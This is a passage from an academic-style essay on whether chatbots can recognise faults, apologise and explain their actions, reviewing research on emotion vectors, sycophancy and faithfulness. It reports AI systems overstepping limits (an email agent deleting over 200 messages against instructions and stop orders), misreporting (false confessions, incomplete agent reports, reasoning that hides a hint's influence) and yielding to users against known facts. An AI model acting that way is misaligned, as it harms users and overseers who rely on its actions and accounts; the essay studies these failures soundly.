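"Guilty" is one of the 171 words, along with "ashamed", "remorseful", "regretful" and "sorry". The vector for "guilty" made words such as "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely in the model's output. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that it responded to a message from a user who had gone to a party and forgotten his mother's birthday, though the guilt in that message was the user's.

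In short steering tests, the researchers added the guilty vector while the model completed a sentence about how an unspecified man feels. The completion described him as ashamed and calling himself "a horrible person". When the sentence was about the model's own feelings, the same vector made the word "guilty" more likely, but the printed sample describes the model as feeling "attentive and ready to help" and uncertain about the depth of its feelings. When asked what had just happened, the model under the guilty vector replied that it had no memory of earlier conversations and did not admit any wrongdoing.

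The closest Sofroniew and colleagues came to testing blame was a message complaining that the model's last response was useless, though the conversation contained no earlier response. The model thanked the user for being direct, and Sofroniew and colleagues describe its response to criticism as calm. The "loving" vector also became more active as the reply began, as it did in every test in this group. This is more like how a patient professional responds than how someone responds when she has just realised that she hurt another person.

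*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's public summary of its research, does not examine how the model reacts to a wrong it has actually done. Its examples of emotional behaviour include models that say they are sorry after a mistake. But its main case studies are about blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and sycophancy, and its discussion of what drives these behaviours focuses on emotions such as desperation, calm, anger and love.

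Researchers could look for functional guilt with a variant of the file-deletion experiment in which either the agent or the user deleted the file and the loss was the same. They could compare how active the guilty vector was in the two cases, then suppress it and see whether the agent made less effort to restore the file or warn the owner. If suppressing the vector reduced that effort only when the agent was at fault, the vector would be serving part of the function of guilt.

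Such a test would also have to address whose guilt the vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model has one set of representations for whoever is speaking and another for the other speaker, and that it uses these same sets for the user, itself and characters in stories. They found none reserved for the assistant. If the guilty vector were active during an apology, the model might just be writing convincing lines for a guilty character. They answer that the model works by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes that character shapes what the model does. This is a good reason to take the representations seriously when predicting the model's conduct, but it is less clear that the model therefore has the first-person attitude that Magnus and colleagues require.

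### A psychological critique

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), who study human emotion, evaluate these findings in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* by asking whether the model's states do what emotions do. They don't think that lacking a body, or even conscious feeling, rules emotions out. In their view, an emotion shapes how someone interprets a situation and reorganises how she responds. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares a person to act, while guilt "motivates reparative behavior".

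They find partial support for the first function. The model evaluates context, but its emotion vectors are consistent, whereas in brain studies, instances of the same human emotion vary considerably in their patterns of activity. They suspect that Sofroniew and colleagues found the model's concept of each emotion, not the emotion itself. On the second function, they object that the model always processes text in the same way. Its emotion vectors influence the output like any other feature of the context, without narrowing attention, speeding up decisions or shifting motivation.

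The distinction between having the concept of guilt and being guilty is sound, since a novelist can understand a murderer's guilt without being guilty. But the objection about consistency depends partly on how Sofroniew and colleagues made the vectors, because averaging over 1,200 stories would bring out what the stories share and hide how they vary. The objection also assumes that machine emotions should resemble brain activity. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, says it is debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains, and comparisons in the other direction are no more reliable.

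Goldenberg and Gross are also too quick to deny any change of motivation, because an agent that blackmails people far more often under steering seems to have become more willing to do it. Their point about attention is harder to assess. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, but how much weight it gives to earlier parts of a conversation depends on its current internal activity. Researchers could measure whether a guilty vector makes it give more weight to what it did wrong.

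Another difficulty is that guilt tends to persist, returning when people would rather think about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and their attempts to find a lasting emotional state failed. They point out that a model can look back at earlier text, so a state that it keeps reconstructing might serve the same function as a lasting one. This could make functional guilt possible during a conversation, but afterward the model would need a stored record to have anything to feel guilty about.

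Goldenberg and Gross's test could also apply to groups. They argue that a crowd facing a threat can have collective fear if its shared attention narrows and it decides faster, even though the crowd has no single body. Björnsson and Hess make a similar argument about corporate guilt.

### Why conscious feeling remains undecided

None of this evidence settles whether a model feels anything. A model can better predict what guilty people will write next if it represents their guilt and how that guilt changes what they do. Training on human text would therefore tend to produce such representations whether or not the model felt guilt.

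Other people are built like us and came to speak of guilt partly because they felt it, which gives us some reason to believe them when they say they feel guilty. A language model learned to speak of guilt from human descriptions of it, so its statements about its own feelings are poor evidence that it does or doesn't feel guilt.

If a state in a model does everything guilt does, functionalists may say it is guilt. Others hold that guilt is partly a matter of how it feels, as Shoemaker's 2007 account seems to assume, so a state with the same role but no feeling would not be enough. Experiments on the model can't decide between these positions, because both sides could accept the same results. Experiments can show whether a state plays the functional role, but so far nobody has shown this for guilt.

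### Which apologies users prefer

People who use chatbots may not care about these questions. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 participants, recruited online, to choose between apologies. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz were all on the research team. The participants read exchanges between a fictional user, Alice, and a chatbot that had made one of three mistakes:

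- It suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who liked problem-solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.
- It gave her a reference to an article that did not exist.
- It got the time of a reservation wrong.

The participants then compared the apologies in pairs. In the rote version, the chatbot said only "I'm sorry" before correcting the mistake. The explanatory version added a cause, such as biases in the chatbot's training data. In the empathic version, the chatbot said "I'm so sorry" and described the harm, for example that a biased recommendation can unfairly limit people's choices.

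Overall, participants preferred the explanatory apology, then the empathic one, and liked the rote one least. For the career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, because some thought the explanation made excuses for sexism or blamed the training data. For the invented article, they had no clear preference. About half of those who chose explanatory apologies said they appreciated the explanation. Among those who rejected an empathic apology, a few complained of false emotion or called it patronising.

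These preferences do not show that uptake occurred. The research team wrote all the apologies, so the study could not test whether a model understood the complaint. The participants were bystanders judging on Alice's behalf, and in every version the chatbot fixed the problem and Alice thanked it. Participants could also prefer one apology to another without believing that the chatbot meant it.

Most participants did not seem to think that the chatbot meant its apology. In about two thirds of their comments on whether chatbots are like people, they said that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotion or consciousness. They rated chatbots' control over, and responsibility for, their actions at an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Those who attributed less agency to chatbots were somewhat more likely to choose the empathic apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that users may value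 considerate language more when they attribute less of a mind to the chatbot. If so, liking an apology's warmth is not evidence that a user believes the chatbot feels it.

Ashktorab and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of uptake. They say it is enough for their purposes that the same words would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely. Their results can help a designer who wants to keep customers. The negative reactions to the training-data explanation also suggest that, in moral accounts too, even a correct explanation of the cause can sound like an excuse if it does not accept fault.

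### What a machine without feeling could still satisfy

A machine that had no feelings, and no state that functioned as feeling, would fail both Macnamara's test and Shoemaker's 2007 test. It could not respond with the remorse that Fricker thinks blame aims to produce, though it could perhaps recognise an accusation and discuss whether it was fair. McKenna would also exempt it from blame, because it could not feel reactive attitudes.

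These theories would have different implications for a machine with a functional counterpart of guilt. A functionalist could argue that the machine would meet Macnamara's requirements if it represented itself as having done wrong, then apologised and made amends. Shoemaker's demand for shared feeling is much harder to interpret functionally.

Even without such a counterpart, a machine could still meet Watson's original condition and Wallace's, which require only understanding. It could also meet Darwall's condition if guilt is only acknowledgement, and Shoemaker's later condition for accountability if taking up the victim's perspective is enough. Shoemaker's condition for answerability is harder to meet than its name suggests, because it includes the capacity for regret. Kiener's strict answerability requires no guilt, but the respondent must be able to explain what happened.

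Protest theorists require even less of the wrongdoer after the wrong has been done. For Talbert, a machine's inability to feel guilt would not by itself make protest against it mistaken. He would still require the machine's conduct to rest on a judgement about reasons, and an apology is not evidence of that, whether or not the machine feels it.

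## Whether a model that gives in to criticism has recognised a fault

An apology is evidence of a fault only if the apologiser would have been less likely to apologise had there been no fault. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tested this with ChatGPT by complaining about advice it had never given. In a new conversation, she wrote that it had urged her start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive, with poor results. ChatGPT replied that it was genuinely sorry and had relied too much on the candidate's "superficial traits". It also apologised for advising her to trade a cow for three beans, and for letting cloned dinosaurs loose in Central Park.

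Someone who complains about a giraffe is obviously joking, and a good comic partner would play along. That explanation is less convincing for Shane's complaint that ChatGPT had told her to plant her radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT admitted the mistake outright, said it had given her generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice in future. A gardener who couldn't remember the conversation might instead have said, "If I told you that, I'm sorry," which leaves open whether she did.

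Shane concludes that all such apologies are improvised and mean nothing. Her examples show that ChatGPT can apologise for faults it never committed. They are too few to show how often it does so, and the value of its apologies depends on the frequency.

### What an apology has to distinguish

A chatbot's apology counts as uptake only if the chatbot can distinguish deserved criticism from undeserved criticism. Suppose users make 200 complaints, half of them deserved, and the chatbot apologises in response to 95 of the deserved complaints and 90 of the undeserved ones. Of its 185 apologies, 95 respond to a real fault, so an apology raises the probability that the chatbot was at fault from 50% to only about 51%. If it had apologised in response to just 10 of the undeserved complaints, the probability would have risen to about 90% (95 of 105).

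A refusal to apologise is also evidence about whether the complaint was fair. The indiscriminate chatbot refuses 15 times and is at fault in 5 of those cases, so a complaint it rejects still has a 33% chance of being fair. The discerning chatbot refuses 95 times and is at fault in 5 of those cases, so the chance is about 5%.

If a share *p* of complaints is deserved, and a chatbot apologises at rate *d* when it is at fault and rate *u* when it is not, the probability of fault after an apology is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*u*). This probability depends on the share of deserved complaints as well as the two rates of apology. If only one complaint in ten were deserved, an apology from the discerning chatbot would raise the probability of fault from 10% to 51%.

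This also matters for communicative theories of blame, because a model that apologises whether or not it was at fault can give only one of the several kinds of moral account that McKenna describes. Unlike the accused friend in Fricker's example, it never helps a user find out that her criticism was mistaken.

### How ratings can teach a model to yield

A chatbot can learn to apologise for things it hasn't done from the ratings that developers use in post-training, though nobody intends this. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed support for this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training on ratings.

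Suppose a model has answered a question correctly, and the user responds, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With invented figures, the process could go as follows:

1. Raters compare two replies. One politely stands by the answer, and the other apologises and changes it. A rater who doesn't know the answer may prefer the apology because it sounds considerate, or because she shares the user's mistake. Suppose raters choose the apology 73% of the time.
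2. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. In the usual method, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. A 73% preference corresponds to a gap of about one point.
3. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, it multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* measures how hard the training pushes, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
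4. Suppose the model would have apologised 20% of the time before this training, which is odds of 1 to 4. If *β* is 1, a one-point gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and the model now apologises about 40% of the time. If *β* is 2, it apologises about 65% of the time.

A moderate preference among raters can thus produce a strong tendency to yield in the model. If raters instead preferred the reply that stood by the answer, the same training would make the model firmer. The training changes little in a model that already almost never yields. Shapira and colleagues add that raters may favour agreement in most comparisons without producing this effect, since a few comparisons in which nearly everyone prefers the correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

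Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief, generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. They then imitated stronger training by drawing more and more replies from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and rarer on the others.

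Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public data on human preferences, labelling each pair for 23 features, such as whether one reply was more truthful or more polite. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred, although truthfulness also helped. They also tested the model that scored replies in the training of Anthropic's Claude 2. It gave a persuasive reply that confirmed the user's misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower than the persuasive reply 45% of the time.

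### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something like this happened in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of its models, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

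The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that users' clicks probably favoured agreeable replies. In its first statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

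Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' approval. It later wrote that this was "the wrong call" and that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

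This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, hedged with "may" and "likely" and offered without measurements. It also concerns flattery and validation more than apology. Still, it supports the general mechanism, because OpenAI added a signal of what pleased users and the resulting model was more inclined to please them. Users in the trial liked being agreed with, so their approval could not reveal the problem.

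### Doubts about the ratings explanation

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that ratings are only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Researchers can obtain a copy of each model from every stage of its training. In post-training, developers usually train a model first on example conversations and then on preferences between replies. Yang and colleagues tested every copy on three benchmarks, which measure whether a model abandons a right answer when challenged, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image.

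In every comparison, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training, when they had seen only the example conversations, were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The most surprising result was on the benchmark for abandoning right answers, where all three models did worst before they had any training as assistants. They gave up 59% to 78% of their right answers at that stage, and 43% to 68% at the end. One possible reason is that in ordinary text, a speaker who meets a firm objection often turns out to be wrong, so a model that merely continues the text will tend to concede.

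In the second study, from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, because agreeing with a user is often right. In three collections of human preferences, the preferred reply was usually about as agreeable as its rival. Where they differed, people favoured the more agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This preference was often strongest when the user's claim was true. But on mistaken claims about morality and relationships, voters in Chatbot Arena, who are ordinary users, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

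These findings rule out the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to flatter, but they are consistent with a subtler one that Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. If users in the data are mostly right, raters will mostly be right to reward agreement, and a model may learn that agreement itself is rewarded. Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis is also consistent with a small average effect, since it predicts that ratings will push a model toward agreement on some questions and away from it on others. Yang and colleagues also studied three models trained on published datasets, not on clicks from a live product like ChatGPT.

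Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot given a profile of the person complaining may therefore be more likely to give in.

### Models challenged after right and wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether models give in to criticism in 2023. They asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly said that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even if it had also admitted every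 real mistake, an admission would have raised the probability that it had made one from 50% to only 50.5%.

That figure shows how little one model's apologies meant, but it covers only cases where the criticism was undeserved. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, also tested models that had started with a wrong answer. It challenged models on mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly forceful rebuttals: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument and a fabricated citation. According to *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark, SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, and in most of these cases the model changed a wrong answer to a right one.

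SycEval counted many successful corrections as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) criticises it for giving the same label to a model that gives in to pressure without new evidence and a model that corrects a wrong answer after a valid challenge. Fanous and colleagues reported the two kinds of change separately, but anyone who quotes the overall rate mixes them up. The fabricated citations also make the results harder to interpret. A person might reasonably reconsider an answer when a stranger cites a medical journal against it, so a model that yields to such a citation may be showing trust in a source rather than a wish to please.

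Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both kinds of change, using the same wording as Sharma and colleagues. He gave four small open models multiple-choice questions from either MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, or ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After the challenge, each model could write a reply before Lee read off its final answer. The last column of the table gives the probability that the original answer was wrong if the model changed it, assuming the answer was equally likely to be right or wrong to begin with.

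| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed (in word pieces) | Wrong answers it corrected | Right answers it abandoned | Probability that the first answer was wrong, given a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | 77% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 33.7% | 19.7% | 63% |
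| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | 93% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74% |

These probabilities are minimum values, because Lee does not count changes from one wrong answer to another. They are also the break-even points in his rule that challenging a model improves its accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B got 66% of the MMLU questions right at first, which is below its break-even point of 76%, so the challenges raised its accuracy. OLMo-2 7B got 76.6% of the science questions right at first, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and its accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance.

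When Qwen3-4B's replies were limited to 96 tokens, its changes of answer were almost useless as a sign that the original answer was wrong. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected more than three times as many of its mistakes on the same questions, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose by only 5 percentage points. The model often seems to have needed space to rework the problem before it could tell whether the objection was fair. Uncertainty does not explain all the remaining failures, since the model also abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

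OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize". Its first answer was right 59% of the time, so even if it conceded every real mistake, it must also have conceded at least about two thirds of the time when it had made none. Yet it abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. A user would therefore learn almost nothing from the apology about whether the first answer was wrong, but would learn something from the final answer. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B never conceded in words while keeping a right answer, though they changed their answers about as readily as OLMo-2 7B.

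Lee's models are small, and his challenge contains no argument, so it tests only how a model responds to displeasure. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes a way to add an argument. A researcher has language models answer multiple-choice questions and give their reasoning, finds pairs of responses that conflict, and presents one response from each pair to the model as the user's rebuttal. A model that weighs arguments should yield more often to sound rebuttals than to unsound ones.

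### Worn down by a persistent user

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models that at first resist a false claim give in when a user keeps insisting on it. A language model played a user who was certain of the claim and insisted on it in new ways for up to 25 turns. They counted a model as having collapsed when it asserted the false claim as its own general view.

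On 100 questions with a false assumption built in, the models collapsed steadily more often as the conversation got longer. Within five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 25% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 51%. Within 25 turns the figures were 65% and 97%, with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in between. A few percentage points of each figure come from questions the model never answered correctly. The models collapsed less often on 100 questions that assumed a stereotype, with rates between 20% and 62%. Of all the tactics, appeals to emotion were most strongly associated with a weaker position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, though a human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88%.

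Tang and colleagues analysed cases in which models that write out their reasoning before replying gave in to users. In 50% to 89% of these cases, the reasoning still contained the correct position. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars' metal electromagnetically, but on the twelfth turn it gave in to a user who insisted that they detect weight. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out.

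Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. "Chooses" may be too strong, because the written reasoning is also generated text and may not reveal what produced the reply. But the reasoning does show that the information needed to reject the criticism was available when the model accepted it. The model's final reply therefore did not report a discovery that it had been wrong.

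### Other people's quarrels

Models are also poor at judging fault between people when one of them is the user. The ELEPHANT benchmark, which Yang and colleagues used, draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For some posts in which the community found the poster blameless, the benchmark includes a version of the same conflict told from the other person's side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is responding to who is asking rather than to what happened. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares newer models on conflicts at home and at work. Of the models it ranks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 validated users least, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most validating. Models tended to validate users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work.

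A chatbot that sides with whoever is speaking will also side with a user who blames it. That would explain why the same chatbot can assure a user that she was right to shout at her sister and accept blame for advice about radishes that it never gave.

### Refusing deserved criticism

A model could avoid admitting undeserved faults by never admitting any. This failure is harder to notice, because a firm reply can look like integrity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot apologises in 5% of deserved cases and 0.5% of undeserved ones. If half of all criticisms are deserved, an apology raises the probability of fault from 50% to 91%, slightly higher than for the discerning chatbot. But a person with a fair complaint will almost always meet a refusal, and she learns almost nothing from it, because the chatbot is at fault in 49% of the cases in which it refuses.

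Models trained to be less sycophantic can also reject many valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models trained on examples of resisting users. When a simulated user hesitantly suggested the correct answers to 1,000 questions that the models had got wrong, they accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of the corrections. A different method, which rewarded the models for reasoning that took their uncertainty into account, raised acceptance to 64.8% in one model and 79.6% in another while still reducing sycophancy.

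Lee found the same trade-off inside a model. He identified a direction in Qwen3-4B's internal activity that distinguished cases in which it kept a right answer from cases in which it gave one up, and he added activity in that direction after the user's challenge. This stopped the model from abandoning right answers, which it had previously done 6.1% of the time, but it also cut its corrections of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee took these answers without letting the model reason first, and under that condition it seems to have a single tendency to change its answer, which a researcher can strengthen or weaken. Other tests in the study suggest that the two behaviours no longer change together when the model can reason first, so letting it do so may be a better remedy.

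A model can also be too stubborn and too yielding at once. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave the models advice, supposedly from another language model, and told them the adviser's accuracy, such as 70%. They could then calculate how much a perfectly rational reasoner would change its confidence. If a model is 75% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 56%, so it should keep its answer.

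The model they studied most closely, Google's Gemma 3 12B, reacted far more strongly. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In the example, a shift of that size would lower its confidence to about 27%, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved its confidence by about the right amount. When its first answer was visible, the model became overconfident and switched after contrary advice only 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden.

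A fair-minded person gives criticism the weight its source and content deserve, and neither reaction does this. In an ordinary chat the earlier answers stay in view, so a user may see either reaction. Gemma did at least respond more to advisers it believed to be more accurate, so it was not treating the advice simply as a sign of displeasure.

### Recognition or accuracy

If a model accepted deserved criticism and rejected undeserved criticism nearly every time, its apologies would be useful, but this would not necessarily show that it had recognised a fault. Lee's experiments measure whether a model can find an error in its own answer. A program that reran its calculation after every complaint and printed "I apologise" whenever the result changed would do very well on them, but nobody would think it understood what was wrong with what it did.

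Mistakes and faults are also different things. A pharmacist who gives out the wrong tablets because the manufacturer mislabelled the box has made a mistake but has an excuse. One who doesn't read the label is at fault, even if she picks the right box. Researchers could test for this difference in the file-deletion experiments. In one version, a coding agent deletes the owner's files although the owner told it not to touch them. In another, it deletes them because the owner wrongly told it they were copies. The owner then complains in the same words both times. An agent that merely kept accurate records would report the deletion in both versions. One that tracked fault would accept the blame in the first and, in the second, express regret for the loss but point out the owner's error.

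A harder test would vary how serious the fault was. A model can correctly admit a fault and still misjudge how bad it was. The Replit agent, for example, seems to have overstated the loss in its confession. Someone who confesses to far more than she did has not quite understood the complaint.

People fail these tests too. A man who is tired of arguing may tell his wife that he is sorry and that she was right about the route, while remaining certain that the other road was faster. By the same arithmetic, if he apologises whenever she is annoyed, she can learn from his apologies only that she is annoyed. But this doesn't show that he can't recognise a fault, since he knows he wasn't wrong and might say so to his brother the next day. DeepSeek V4 Pro's behaviour with the traffic lights looks much like this, since it kept the right answer in its reasoning while giving it up in its reply. Constant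 apology is therefore better evidence that a system's apologies are worthless than that it can't recognise faults.

The comparison has limits. The husband wants peace, and his apology is partly a sincere attempt to get it, whereas Magnus and colleagues doubt that a chatbot wants to smooth anything over. His wife can also weigh his empty apologies against other evidence, such as the times she has seen him wince at a mistake before anyone mentioned it or ring a colleague at night to put something right. Someone who knows a chatbot only through its replies to complaints has no such evidence.

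To tell whether a model has recognised a fault, it helps to look at what it does before anyone complains, because an admission made then can't be a response to the user's displeasure. According to press reports, the Replit agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked about it, so it may have been telling him what he seemed to expect. If an agent stopped in the middle of a task to report that it had just deleted the wrong files, its report would be much better evidence, provided it didn't also report deletions that never happened.

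How much more a theorist would require depends on her account of uptake. Wallace, who requires only understanding, would have little reason to deny uptake to a model that told faults from excuses, judged their seriousness correctly and admitted faults that nobody had noticed. Macnamara would still ask whether the model could feel guilty, and McKenna whether it treated the complaint as a reason or, like Stout's Martin, only as a cue. Martin knows which reactions follow which acts but often not why, and the excuse cases are designed to detect a model like him. If a model handled new excuses well, including ones unlike any in its training text, it would be much harder to dismiss it as merely doing what Martin does.

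## Whether a model can explain what it did and act differently afterwards

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. In the main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails while she typed orders to stop. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces her post about having to run to the computer.

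The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it wrote, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It called the deletions wrong, apologised, wrote "It won't happen again," and said it had saved a hard rule in its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting.

This reply gives an account of the act and commits to acting differently. The account, the stage of the exchange that McKenna calls the moral account, was probably wrong about why the emails disappeared. According to TechBriefly, the larger inbox overfilled the agent's context. The software then condensed the older material, a step known as compaction, and the summary left out Yue's instruction. Fortune (2026) also mentions "compaction effects". If this is right, the rule had dropped out of the text the agent was working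 from, and the agent "remembered" it because Yue had just repeated it. A person who had lost the instruction this way would have at least a partial excuse, but the agent's output described a knowing violation.

### Where a model's explanation comes from

A model can explain an act from three possible sources. It can read the transcript, including any record of its own commands, as an outsider could. It can draw on the reasons people usually give for such acts, learned in training. It may also be able to use the internal activity that produced the act, since its internal states for earlier text are available when it computes later text in the same conversation. Only this last source would resemble the knowledge people claim to have of their own reasons. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model uses it, because raters like a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. *Training Language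 Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that such explanations may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

The transcript is a good source for what an agent did, but agents use it selectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with logs of their actions. The typical session contained 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, and a report mentioned only 9.4% of what the agent had done. A report as long as the log would be useless, so most of this shortening is harmless. But about a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as all tests having passed, and these are the hardest to confirm from a log of actions.

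The transcript is a poor source for why an agent acted. It shows that the file was there and that a command deleted it, but not what made the agent decide to delete it.

### Testing a stated reason

Some researchers test a model's stated reasons by planting a cause they can check them against. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and added hints toward a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The share that did ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, it was 53.9% across the models. A keyword count found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are often all that a user reads.

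Young takes this gap as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The gap could also arise because final answers are shorter and leave most things out. The percentages depend on the method, since Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Even on the most generous figures, many users get a false account. A user who asks why a chatbot changed its answer may be told that the evidence favours the new one, when the chatbot changed it because of her own opinion.

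*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. At other times it can be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer. Many of the acts people complain about, such as sending an email or deleting a file, take little working out, so the reasoning written alongside them may be less reliable.

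Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do without planted causes. Their idea is that a true explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the next. They had a model decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its decision. Other language models then predicted its decision about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes:

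gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% with them, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, or about 27%. For the 18 models in the study, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations of the same decision written by another model helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's account of its own decision draws partly on information outsiders lack.

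However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. If a person did this, we would conclude that the principle had not decided the first case. This example is not typical, because in most of the data the misleading explanations had more to do with task-relevant features, such as education when predicting income, than with sex or race.

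Altehenger and Menges doubted that current systems can explain or justify what they did. That is too strong, because these models' explanations do carry information. But some of the explanations are misleading, and a user who sees only one can't tell whether it is among them.

### What a model can report about its internal states

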